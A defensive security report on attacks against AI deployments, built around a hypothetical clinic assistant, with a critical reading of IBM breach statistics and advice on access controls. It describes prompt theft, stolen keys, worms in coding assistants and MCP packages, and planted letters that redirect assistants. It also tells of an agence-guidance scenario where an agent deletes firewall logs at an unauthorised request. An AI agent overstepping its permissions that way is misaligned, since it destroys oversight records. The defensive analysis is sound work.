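### Stolen prompts

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reported in November 2026 that attackers had stolen prompts from three companies that run AI models for other businesses. The thefts had continued for months before researchers discovered them. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many such companies, stopped using the three. It also removed 125 connections to models from its "zero data retention" option, for customers who do not want the company running the model to store their prompts.

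If the clinic used one of these companies, a stolen prompt could contain everything in the assistant's context, including a patient's records. The thief would get the exact text without having to reconstruct it from a model. A promise to delete prompts afterwards would not help if somebody copied them as they arrived. Choosing a model that resists injection would not prevent the theft either, because the model would be working normally.

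### Stolen keys and borrowed computers

Companies that sell access to models give each customer a key, and programmers often store it in a settings file. If a programmer puts that file on a public web server by mistake, anyone can read it. Check Point describes a campaign called Bissa Scanner that took keys and logins from more than 30,000 exposed files. Logins for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were the most common kind stolen.

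Someone who steals an access key has the same permissions as its owner. Criminals resell such access, a trade known as "LLMjacking". Buyers use the model cheaply at the owner's expense, and the owner also gets the blame if a buyer uses it for a crime. The theft does not give buyers the model's weights, but it may expose the owner's data, depending on what else the key gives access to.

Sysdig, a security company, describes an intruder who found an Ollama server with no login, confirmed that it responded and connected an attack tool to it. The tool included a routine for confirming a break-in, so the intruder was apparently using the server's model to attack somebody else. Sysdig points out that an open server comes with no usage limit or invoice, and that its use is hard to trace to the intruder. The owner lost control of the computer even though the intruder exploited no software flaw and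 may not have taken any data.

Lenhard also describes a market that resells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts that sellers registered in bulk. Such accounts would be useful for model extraction. The employee at the partner hospital who sent the clinic thousands of invented cases from one account would be fairly easy to notice, but the same cases spread over hundreds of accounts would look much more like ordinary use. Cheap access has other uses, though, so the market's existence does not show how many of its customers are copying models.

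### Worms in coding tools

Coding assistants are attractive targets because they run on programmers' computers, often with permission to read files, run commands and publish software. They also read certain files automatically when a programmer opens a project, and treat the contents as instructions. Anyone who can change one of those files can influence every later session.

GlassWorm is a program that copies itself from one software project to another. According to Check Point, it hid in add-ons for programming tools using invisible characters. It then spread into MCP packages in more than 150 code repositories, the online folders where programmers store and share their work. It used an AI tool to write the notes on its changes so that they looked like a human programmer's.

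Check Point describes another worm that installed itself permanently in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and in similar tools. Such worms add their own MCP servers and steal keys as they spread. The attacker first gets into a trusted project, then uses the permissions the programmer has already given the assistant. Because the stolen keys can open other projects, the worm is hard to stop by cleaning one computer.

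Keys also leak without a worm, when programmers publish them by accident. Claude Code keeps a file of the commands a programmer has approved, and these sometimes include a password or key. Check Point searched about 46,500 published software packages and found this file in 428 of them. Roughly 33 of the files, or about one in 13, contained a working key. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the packages searched, but one key may be enough to let an attacker change software that thousands of people install.

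### Would anyone notice model inversion?

None of these incidents involved model inversion, and these measurements could have detected little of it. Searches of web pages find planted instructions, and internet scans find open servers. Someone trying to infer a patient's illness would gain nothing by querying a decoy, because it was not trained on patient data.

Three public catalogues are the obvious places to look for confirmed cases. MITRE ATLAS lists techniques for attacking AI systems and gives examples, while the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor collect reports of harm. The results of a search for "inversion" in any of them would need careful reading. ATLAS includes researchers' exercises as well as criminal attacks, and the OECD's monitor has classified demonstrations, such as GrafanaGhost, as realised harm. All three also depend largely on information that is already public.

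An absence of reported cases would be weak evidence that model inversion is rare. If each malicious inversion had a 1% chance of being noticed and reported, and a hundred had occurred independently, the chance that none had been reported would still be about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Criminals will probably seldom use model inversion. Those who want records in bulk will nearly always find it easier to look for an open database or a stolen key. Anyone who found the company server that Zhou and colleagues discovered could read 5,000 customers' telephone numbers exactly as the company had stored them. Inversion gives only an uncertain guess about one person, and the best attacks for reconstructing faces need the model's weights and a large collection of similar photographs.

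This argument is much weaker when somebody wants to know one thing about one person. Anna's employer needed only a published model and the box on her desk. The calculation would leave no trace in the clinic's logs, and Anna might never learn why she lost her job. The employer might not think of it as an attack. If such cases exist, they would most likely come to light through a lawsuit or a whistleblower.

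## What surveys of breached organisations report

Public catalogues would miss most cases of model inversion, but researchers can also ask organisations about breaches in confidence, as IBM does for its yearly study of data breaches. IBM first asked about the security of AI systems in 2025. Nearly a quarter of the organisations that reported an AI breach said it involved model inversion, and fewer reported prompt injection. This is surprising because inversion is hard to notice and is rarely the easiest way to steal data.

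### Who took part

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews. IBM pays for the study, analyses the results and publishes them. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) is based on 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations with people who knew about the breach, including chief executives and heads of finance as well as technical staff. The 2026 study covered 602 organisations and 3,558 interviews, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026).

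Since the study covers only breached organisations, its percentages are not yearly risks. If one organisation in 50 had a breach of the kind studied each year, and 21% of those breaches involved AI, the yearly risk of an AI breach would be about one in 240. The study also leaves out very small and very large breaches. In 2025 it covered only those with 2,960 to 113,620 compromised records, so it could not include a case in which an employer inferred one woman's gene.

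Ponemon chooses participants by judgement and recruits a different set each year. IBM warns that nobody can calculate margins of error for such a sample, and that Ponemon did not check whether organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did. IBM believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy or security programmes. If so, AI security may be worse in organisations outside the sample.

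Few of the organisations surveyed resemble the clinic. Hospitals and clinics made up 2% of the 2025 sample, or about 12 organisations. If they had AI breaches at the same rate as the whole sample, only one or two of them had one.

### From 13% to 21% in a year

The table gives the main results, with approximate numbers of organisations worked out from the percentages. Most of the 2026 figures come from a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

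| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations studied | 600 | 602 |
| Reported a breach of AI models or applications | 13% (78) | 21% (126) |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% (76) | 92% (116) |
| Reported an incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |

Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. For example, a receptionist might paste patients' messages into a public chatbot. In 2025, IBM counted shadow AI incidents separately from the 13%, which covered approved systems.

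A rise from 13% to 21% would be very unlikely to happen by chance in two random samples of this size, but these samples were not random. Organisations may also have become better at recognising AI breaches. In 2025, another 8% were unsure whether their breach had involved an AI system. In the extreme case where all of these breaches had, the 2025 figure would already have been 21%, and better investigation could explain the whole increase. Companies also use more AI than they did a year earlier, which would increase the number of AI breaches even if each system had become no easier to attack.

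### Nineteen organisations

The 2025 report divides the AI breaches by type. "Model evasion" means altering an input so that a model gives a wrong output, and "data poisoning" means tampering with a model's training data.

| Type of incident | Share of organisations with an AI breach | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain (compromised apps, APIs or plug-ins) | 30% | 23 |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 |
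| Model evasion | 21% | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 |

The ranking of model inversion above prompt injection is close to meaningless, because the two would have tied if three of the organisations that chose inversion had chosen injection instead. Even in a random sample of 78, the margins of error would run from roughly 15% to 35% for inversion and from 10% to 25% for injection.

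IBM (2025) acknowledged in its press release that organisations with an AI breach were a small part of the sample. The main report overstates one result by saying that the "majority" of AI incidents involved software hosted by an outside vendor. The figure is 29%, compared with 26% each for open-source models and models trained in-house. Showing which kind is riskier would also require knowing how many organisations used each.

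### Do missing access controls explain the breaches?

To judge whether the 97% and 92% figures are evidence that poor access controls lead to AI breaches, one needs to know how common such controls are among organisations that did not have an AI breach. If 97% of all organisations lacked proper controls, the same share of victims would lack them even if controls made no difference. IBM does link breaches to poor oversight in general, writing that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached".

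The 2026 study comes close to providing this. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If this question and the one behind the 92% meant the same thing, Bayes' rule would give

P(AI breach | no controls) = 0.92 × 0.21 / 0.60 ≈ 32%

P(AI breach | controls) = 0.08 × 0.21 / 0.40 ≈ 4%

That is 116 of the 361 organisations without controls and 10 of the 241 with them. Organisations without controls would be about eight times as likely to report an AI breach. This comparison is much more informative than the 92% alone, but it does not mean that adding access controls would cut the clinic's risk to an eighth.

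The two questions probably had different meanings. One figure is for organisations that used access controls, while the other is for organisations that lacked *proper* ones. After a breach, almost any control looks inadequate. Suppose that controls had no effect, so that 40% of the 126 organisations with an AI breach, or about 50, had some and the other 76 had none. If 40 of the 50 with controls later judged them improper, 116 organisations, or 92%, would count as lacking proper controls. Hindsight could therefore produce the whole ratio without any real difference in risk.

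Organisations with access controls also differ from others in ways that affect their risk. They probably have more security staff, install updates sooner and know which AI systems they run. Some of the difference in breach rates would remain if they removed only the controls.

Studying only breached organisations can distort the comparison too. Suppose 1,000 large companies have AI access controls, 1,000 small ones do not, and 20 in each group have an AI breach. If the large companies have 480 breaches of other kinds and the small ones have 180, AI accounts for 4% of the large companies' breaches (20 of 500) and 10% of the small companies' (20 of 200). A study of breached companies would make the small ones look two and a half times as vulnerable to AI breaches, although the risk is 2% in both groups.

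Some errors work in the opposite direction. An organisation that uses no AI has no access controls for it and cannot suffer an AI breach. If 100 of the 361 organisations without controls used no AI, the AI breach rate among the rest would be 44%, not 32%. Organisations without access controls may also keep poorer records and so miss some of their AI breaches.

The ratio could therefore overstate or understate the true effect, although hindsight is probably the largest source of error. A better study would record each organisation's controls before any breach and then follow similar organisations over time. The clinic can restrict its assistant's database account without waiting for such a study, because the benefit is clear from how the attacks work.

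News reports describe the findings even less precisely. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) wrote that 92% of organisations whose AI models came under attack "failed to properly control access to those tools", which presents the organisations' own assessment of their controls as established fact. It also quoted IBM's researchers calling the incidents the "predictable" outcome of weak identity controls. The researchers may be right about individual cases, but a survey that asks about controls only after a breach cannot show what was predictable beforehand.

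### Why do so many victims report model inversion?

Inversion may really be common, with victims keeping it quiet. Companies rarely publish the details of a breach, and Ponemon promised not to identify them, so its interviews could include attacks that never reach a public catalogue. But victims can report only the attacks they notice, and prompt injection usually leaves more traces than inversion. If the answers depended mainly on detection, victims should report injection more often than inversion.

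It seems more likely that respondents used the term loosely. The 2025 report did not define model inversion, and its chart of incident types has no category for an assistant that showed someone data it should not have. If the clinic's assistant fetched the wrong patient's letter from the document store and quoted it to a stranger, a finance director who had to choose among the five types might well pick inversion, because sensitive data came out of the model. The five shares total 107%, so most organisations apparently chose only one type, whether or not it fitted.

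In 2026, IBM published a definition of model inversion in which attackers analyse a model's outputs to "infer or reconstruct sensitive training data". This is close to the research meaning, though it would also cover training-data extraction. Baker Donelson's summary describes inversion as extracting sensitive data from a model, which could include nearly any leak through a chatbot. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a passage that calls inversion and prompt injection "behavioral attacks" that "undermine how AI models reason and respond". That fits prompt injection, but model inversion does not change how a model responds, as in the example of Anna's employer, who used the dosing model exactly as its makers intended.

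Respondents' mistakes could also account for much of the result. The 19 organisations are about 3% of the 600 in the study. In any large survey, a few people misunderstand a question, misremember or guess. When an event is rare, false reports of it can outnumber true ones. If no inversion had occurred but 3% of the organisations had wrongly reported it, the study would still have found about as many cases as it did.

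Some of the 19 may still be genuine. A bank whose security team found thousands of systematic queries to a credit model would have good reason to suspect inversion or model extraction. But nobody can tell from the survey whether a respondent had a case like that or a badly configured chatbot. The simplest way to find out would be to ask respondents what the attacker sent, what the system returned and how the organisation knew, and to let researchers classify the incidents.

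### The $6 million inversion

Inversion also had the highest average cost of any type of AI incident in 2026, at $6.07 million, followed by prompt injection at $5.89 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. The web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) includes the cost of inversion, rounded to $6 million, among its headline figures.

These amounts cover the whole breach, including investigating it, notifying people, paying fines and losing customers, so they do not measure how much inversion adds to the cost of a breach. An organisation that reported both inversion and prompt injection could count towards both averages. Interviewees marked their estimates on a number line instead of giving exact amounts, which helped to protect confidentiality and persuaded more of them to answer.

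The average costs are based on few organisations. In IBM (2026), the two most common causes of AI breaches were cloud misconfigurations and compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, at 27% each. If inversion was on the same list, at most 27% of the 126 organisations, or about 34, reported it. With 34 organisations, a single breach that cost $12 million instead of $6 million would explain the whole gap between the average costs of inversion and injection.

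The extra cost of AI breaches in general is also new in the 2026 figures. In 2025, breaches that targeted an organisation's AI cost an average of $4.46 million, almost the same as the $4.44 million for all breaches. For 2026, *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) gives $5.33 million for breaches with an AI incident and $4.70 million for those without. These two figures do not fit the overall average of $4.99 million. If 21% of organisations averaged $5.33 million and the other 79% averaged $4.70 million, the overall average would be $4.83 million. Either IBM defined the groups differently for this comparison or some organisations belonged to neither.

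For the clinic, the causes of these breaches matter more than the costs. Compromised plug-ins and badly configured cloud services are familiar problems, and IBM concludes that many AI breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than flaws in a particular model. Incidents in the field are consistent with this conclusion.

### Missing governance, at 63% or 87%

The 2025 report gives two figures for the share of organisations without rules for managing AI. It first reports that 63% had no AI governance policy, then a few pages later that 87% had "no governance policies or processes to mitigate AI risk". The second figure may cover only organisations with an AI breach, as the chart beside it does, but this is not stated in the text. Even then, it is hard to reconcile with the chart, which shows that 32% regularly audited their models. An audit is surely a process for reducing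 risk, so at most 68% could have had none.

The 63% also combines the 41% of organisations that had no policy with the 22% that were still writing one. In 2026 the total rose to 68%, which Emerging Europe breaks down into 35% with no policy and 33% with one in development. IBM presented the rise as a sign that oversight was falling further behind. A smaller share of organisations had a finished policy, but the share that had not started one also fell, by six percentage points.

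Other figures also depend on which organisations are counted. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations required approval from their IT department before deploying AI, down from 45% in 2025. In the 2025 report, however, the 45% applied only to organisations with a governance policy. Those requiring approval made up about 17% of all 600 organisations surveyed.

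The 2025 report's summary contains another error, which probably came from adding two percentages. According to the summary, AI incidents led to "broad data compromise" in 60% of cases. The detailed results have no such category, but they list unauthorised access to sensitive data in 31% of cases and loss of data integrity in 29%. Adding the two gives 60%, but it counts an organisation twice if it reported both.

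The 2026 study also asked about non-human identities, such as the account the clinic's assistant uses to search records. Only 46% of organisations secured these accounts in their AI work. Of those, 36% monitored how the accounts behaved, which is about one in six of all organisations. At the rest, a hijacked assistant could probably use its permissions in unusual ways for some time before anyone noticed.

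IBM has a commercial interest in these results. Emerging Europe points out that IBM sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour, and IBM's article on the 2026 study ends with links to some of them. Emerging Europe adds that this does not make the data wrong, which is fair, and IBM publishes the study's limitations in unusual detail. The interest is more likely to affect which numbers IBM puts in its headlines. Reporting that 97% of organisations with AI-related breaches lacked access controls is better for sales than emphasising that the figure comes from 78 organisations that were not randomly selected.

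### What an official survey adds

The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) was commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office, which have no product to sell. It included interviews with a random sample of 2,112 businesses, whether or not they had suffered a breach. The margin of error for the full sample is at most 2.6 percentage points. The Office for Statistics Regulation, an outside body, examined the survey in its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey*, while Ponemon's method is confidential.

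In late 2025, 21% of British businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were considering it. Of these businesses, 24% had security practices for managing the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans to.

The 24% figure covers businesses that did not yet have any AI to protect, so it may understate how many AI users had taken precautions. The businesses with security practices make up 24% of 31%, or about 7.4% of all businesses. Even if all of them were among the 21% that already used AI, only about 35% of AI users would have had such practices. This upper limit is close to the 40% in IBM's study that used access controls, although a "practice" could be as simple as a rule against pasting customers' details into a chatbot. There is therefore some independent support for IBM's claim that most organisations have weak controls on AI,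 and the weakness is not confined to organisations that have been breached.

The official survey cannot be used to check IBM's figures for AI breaches because it has no category for them. Phishing is by far the most common attack it lists, affecting 38% of businesses. A theft of records through the clinic's assistant would probably count as outsiders gaining access to files, which only about 1% of businesses reported.

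The two studies also report very different costs. The median British business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and 95% put it at £4,000 or less. IBM's 2025 average for the United Kingdom was $4.14 million. Most of the difference comes from what each study counts. DSIT includes fraudulent emails that fooled nobody, while IBM includes only breaches with thousands of compromised records. Most British businesses also have fewer than ten employees. A clinic with 30,000 patients could have either kind of incident, but IBM's average is not a reasonable estimate of what an ordinary attack would cost it.

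DSIT accepts that its survey probably misses some breaches. Businesses can report only what they have detected, and those with the most embarrassing incidents may refuse to take part. Adding a question about AI breaches would not solve the problem. A sample of 2,112 businesses contains roughly 440 that use AI. If 1% of those had an AI breach in a year, the survey would find four or five cases, too few to divide into inversion, prompt injection and other types. DSIT does not publish results for groups with an effective sample below 30, and to find 30 cases at that rate it would have to interview about 14,000 businesses.

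## Why access controls for AI systems are often missing

The clinic's assistant needs access controls at six points, and a strong control at one does little to make up for a missing control at another. For example, a patient login on the website doesn't protect a backup copy of the model's weights. Survey questions about whether an organisation has access controls for its AI therefore provide little information about where the gaps are or what causes them.

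| Where | A proper control at the clinic | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Only the account that runs the models can read the files, including backups | A thief copies a model trained on patients' data and attacks it at leisure |
| Query interface | Users log in, and the software limits how many requests each can make | The employee at the partner hospital copies the triage model |
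| Document store | A search covers only what the person asking may read | One patient's letter turns up in another's answer |
| Each tool | The tool checks every request against the permissions of both the assistant and the patient | A planted letter makes the assistant open other patients' records |
| The assistant's identity | The assistant has its own account, with keys that soon expire | A stolen key opens 30,000 records for months |
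| Log | It shows who asked for what and what the assistant did, and the assistant cannot change it | Nobody can work out who read the records |

### Tokens, accounts and logs

Programs usually get access to a tool with a token, a string of characters that they present instead of a password. A token carries scopes, which are named permissions, such as permission to read files but not change them. *Authorization* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification that covers access to tools, requires a server to reject any token issued for a different server. Someone who stole the token for a clinic's appointment book could not use it to open patient records on another server.

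Most tokens work for anyone who holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in settings files and logs. A stolen token is much less useful to a thief if it expires in ten minutes than if it lasts a year.

The assistant also needs its own account. If it works under the receptionist's account and a planted letter makes it cancel 40 appointments, the log will show that she cancelled them. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and linking that identity to the user or system that operates the agent. The database can then allow only actions that both the assistant and the user it acts for are permitted to take. For example, suppose the assistant may open any record but make no payments, while a patient may open her own record and pay her own bills. When acting for her,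 the assistant can only open her record.

Logs need protection from the agents whose actions they record. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. An employee who has no right to delete logs asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's account can write to every file, so the agent deletes them. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to halt an agent.

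A good log also distinguishes what a person asked for from what the agent did. Two industry coalitions urged this in comments to NIST, Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. At the clinic, this means storing the patient's question next to the assistant's tool calls. Because the log then contains medical information, it needs controls as strict as those on the records.

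### How a search index loses its permissions

The clinic's records system lets a patient open only her own record and a nurse open only those of her ward. To make the letters searchable, a program copies each one, cuts it into passages and stores them in an index, each with an embedding that represents its meaning. The program has to read every letter, so it runs under an account that can open all 30,000 records.

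If the program that builds the search index copies text without recording who may read it, the search software has no permissions to check.

Ruth, a patient, logs in and asks what the surgeon wrote about her kidneys. The software finds the five passages in the index closest in meaning to her question. If 300 other patients have letters that match the question about as well as hers, the chance that Ruth's letter is among the five is 5 in 301, or about 1 in 60. The model will usually receive five passages about other patients, even though nobody has attacked the system.

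The clinic could add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to discuss only the logged-in patient. But the model can't always tell whose letter it has, because a passage from the middle may read "her kidney function has fallen since March" and contain no name. Even if every passage had a name and the model obeyed the instruction 99.9% of the time, it would still leak something about every two days at 500 such questions a day. Someone who tried different wordings to get at other patients' information could make it leak much more often.

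Even a refusal can leak information. If the assistant replies that it can't discuss Mr Hale's dialysis, Ruth learns that he is on dialysis. By then, the application has also sent his letter to the model, which an outside company may run, and perhaps saved the letter in a log.

The system could also search the whole index and remove other patients' passages from the results before the model receives them. This protects Mr Hale, but 59 times out of 60 it would leave no results for Ruth, and the assistant would tell her that it could find no letter about her kidneys. If the assistant also reported how many results it had withheld, she could search for a neighbour's name and an illness, and the number might reveal whether the neighbour had it.

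The filter therefore has to come before the search. The application takes Ruth's patient number from her login, not from anything she types, and searches only the passages marked with that number. If each patient has about 20 passages, the application ranks 20 instead of 600,000. The model never receives Mr Hale's letter, so it can't reveal it however anyone words the request.

Staff permissions are harder because they change. If the clinic copies them into the index every Sunday and a nurse moves to another ward on Monday, she can search her old ward's letters for six more days. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can exploit stale permissions like this when a system checks access once and then relies on the result. Checking permissions in the records system at every search solves the problem but makes each search somewhat slower.

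A language model's weights have no filter that limits what each user can see. If a clinic trains a model on patients' messages, the model keeps no record of who may see what it learned from each one, so anyone who can use the model can try to extract any of it. The clinic therefore has to decide before training whether to leave sensitive messages out or restrict the finished model to staff who are entitled to read them all.

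### Software designed for a single computer

The proposed explanation with the clearest evidence is that software ships without a login. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers originally had in mind one application, such as Claude Desktop, communicating with a program on the same machine. A login would have added little, because anyone who could reach the program was already using the computer. Ollama's default settings are based on the same assumption. Both designs were reasonable for their first use but became dangerous when people connected the software to the internet.

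Authorisation is still optional in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which helps to explain why Zhou and colleagues found so many open tool servers. Requiring a login would not be enough, since the OAuth servers they tested also had flaws. Authorisation is also hard to build. The maintainers of MCP (2026) report that developers spend more of their integration time on it than on anything else. They also report close to half a billion downloads of their main toolkits each month, so even a small improvement in the defaults could protect many systems.

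Divided responsibility makes the problem worse. The clinic's assistant might use a model from one company, a tool server from another and a records database from a third. The patient's token is valid only at the tool server, so the server needs another credential to open the database. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) notes that the MCP specification doesn't cover this second step. The easiest solution is to use one account with broad access for every patient, but then requests to the database no longer identify the patient.

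In that case, the tool server's maker could correctly claim that it followed the specification, and the database's maker could correctly claim that its permissions worked. Only the clinic could see the whole chain, but it probably has the least expertise. This account convincingly explains how such a gap arises, but it doesn't show how many gaps arise that way.

### Haste and unapproved tools

According to a NIST post, early agent projects put features and quick returns ahead of security. A long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working, and the prototype might then go into service with the same key. The post is informed opinion rather than measurement, since it draws on public comments and conversations with people in the field.

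The British government's survey offers a little support for haste as an explanation, since more businesses planned to introduce security practices for AI than already had them. But haste doesn't explain very well why many others had no plans at all. Those businesses may have thought that the tools they used held nothing worth protecting.

Staff use of unapproved AI is a separate problem. When a receptionist pastes patients' messages into a public chatbot, the clinic has no account to restrict and no log to read. But such incidents can't explain the gaps that IBM found in approved systems.

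The two problems overlap when employees run agents on their own computers. NIST points out that such an agent often runs under the employee's account, so it can open whatever the employee can, and that it is hard to keep a central list of these agents. Banning them might drive people back to public chatbots. NIST advises that for consumers the secure option also has to be the easy one, and this probably applies to employees too.

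### Identity systems built for people

Most organisations designed their accounts for employees, who join, log in with a password and a phone, and eventually leave. An AI agent may exist for three minutes, run in a hundred copies or start other agents to do part of its work. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

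This hardly excuses the clinic, though. Companies have given accounts to payroll programs and backup software for decades. NIST lists established standards that can give each running program an identity and issue it short-lived, narrow permissions. In IBM's 2026 study, fewer than half of organisations secured the non-human identities in their AI work. Since suitable methods existed, the failure to secure these identities looks more like neglect than a lack of technology.

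Missing access controls are easier to explain when a clinic doesn't run the agent itself. A patient might give her password to a software assistant that books appointments for her. The clinic would see an ordinary login and couldn't tell whether she or the software was making the requests. Standards bodies are working on credentials that would identify such an agent and tie it to its user, but NIST says this work is still in its early phases.

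Access control is also unsolved for chains of agents. If the clinic's assistant requests a result from a laboratory's agent, and that agent calls a third, each should receive only the permissions it needs for its part of the job. Standards for narrowing permissions at each step are still under development.

### Permissions for tasks nobody can predict

An agent with standing permissions keeps them even when its current task doesn't need them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In another of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and never reviews the decision. An attacker who compromises a minor tool then uses the agent to approve payments, and the log looks normal because a trusted agent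 approved them.

The agencies invented these cases, so they show how the problem can develop but not how common it is. The flaws found in real products are better evidence. EchoLeak was serious because Copilot had such wide access, which was also why companies wanted Copilot.

MCP lets an application start with few permissions and add more later. When a tool server refuses a request because the token lacks the necessary scope, the application asks the user to approve a new token. The specification advises requesting the old scopes along with the new one, so that the user doesn't lose permissions she has already granted.

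A patient might first let the assistant read her record, and later let it send an email to her doctor. Both requests are sensible, but the new token covers both. If the assistant then opens a malicious letter, it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. A separate token for each task would prevent this, but the patient would have to approve requests more often. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that badly configured scopes may already require frequent interaction with the user.

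People who are asked to approve an AI assistant's actions soon stop reading the requests. NIST compares the problem to an attack on phone logins, in which a criminal sends one approval request after another until the victim taps "yes". Suppose a receptionist approves 400 of the assistant's actions a day, and one in 10,000 is malicious. On average, she would see a malicious one only every 25 working days, after about 10,000 harmless ones, and by then she would probably have stopped paying attention.

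The agencies therefore recommend human approval for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. NIST also mentions letting a user approve a plan once for a whole task. This reduces the number of approval requests, but it suits only tasks whose steps the agent can plan in advance.

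Narrow permissions can make an agent less useful, as DRIFT's effect on ordinary tasks showed in the laboratory. A company may therefore have good reason to give its agent broad access, especially if the agent handles only the company's own data. The clinic, however, gets most of the benefit from a more capable assistant, while its patients suffer most of the harm from a leak, so it will tend to grant more access than they would choose.

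### Treating a refusal as a lock

Access controls are often missing partly because an instruction to keep secrets takes a minute to write and usually seems to work. A clinic might test its AI assistant by asking for another patient's record ten times and get ten refusals. But if the assistant failed once in a thousand requests on average, ten tests would find no failure 99% of the time (0.999¹⁰). By contrast, a programmer can check whether a database enforces a permission by reading the rule.

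The number of organisations that make this mistake is unknown. NIST writes that guardrails in the model alone are "not yet fully equipped" to deal with agents' security problems, but gives no figures. Microsoft showed a similar habit when it apparently added a filter after the Copilot Studio attack, but that example concerns only one product.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend explicit rules about what an agent must not do, together with hard limits that the agent can't override. Some rules can only be instructions to the model, such as not recommending a dose of sleeping pills, because no database permission can express them. But the database can enforce a rule about who may read which record, so the clinic has no reason to leave that rule to the model.

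### How much of this is new?

NIST regards many of these failures as decades-old problems with identity systems. People shared passwords, left keys in files and gave accounts too much access long before anyone deployed AI agents. Office search engines also had to respect document permissions before language models existed. The six agencies likewise advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing security programmes.

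This is good advice for most of the clinic's problems and makes them cheaper to fix. But agents can make an old weakness worse. An employee may have access to a thousand folders and open only five, so a password forgotten in one of the others is unlikely to cause trouble. An agent that searches all thousand will find it. NIST warns that agents may use such credentials to gain further access, even when their own permissions are narrow.

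Two difficulties are also specific to AI. The clinic can't attach permissions to what a model has learned, and instructions in a letter can redirect an assistant that is authorized to open the record. Permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access, as one reader objected in a comment on the NIST post. They still limit how many patients a single mistake or attack can affect.

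### What standards and law ask for

Most of the published advice is voluntary. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications and its 2026 list for agents are optional checklists for developers. The joint guidance of May 2026 isn't law either, although it is unusually strict. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". On a plain reading, the clinic's assistant should answer questions about leaflets and opening hours but not handle medical records.

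That may be too cautious for an assistant that can open only the logged-in patient's record and can't send anything, but it seems about right for the clinic's assistant, which has access to every record and its own mailbox.

NIST hasn't finished its work on agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the February 2026 draft by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST is still inviting comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which has no completed guideline. A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

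A related NIST project will adapt the institute's general catalogue of security controls to AI, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* so far lists only an outline for models that make predictions. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 required US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence". In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and much of that advice should also be useful for agents' tokens.

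Authorisation is optional in MCP, but a developer who includes it for a server on the web is expected to follow the specification, which has many mandatory parts, such as checking that each token was issued for that server. The July version also puts the name of the requested tool at the top of each message, so that a separate gateway can reject the request without reading the rest. Because MCP is a technical standard, a developer who ignores these rules breaks no law, though other software may not connect to the server.

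Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding but does not yet apply to anyone. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter how they are used or what they produce. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against AI-specific attacks, including tampering with training data, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality, which would presumably include model inversion. The article doesn't prescribe particular access controls, so technical standards will have to settle much of what it requires in practice.

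These duties were due to start in August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as employment, education and credit. AI built into regulated products as a safety component has until 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The delay is meant to give standards bodies time to finish the technical standards.

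The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so Article 15 could apply to the clinic's triage model if the clinic used it in emergencies. The duty falls mainly on a system's provider, which would probably be the clinic, since it trained the model. An assistant that only answers questions and books blood tests may not count as high-risk, in which case Article 15 would not apply to it.

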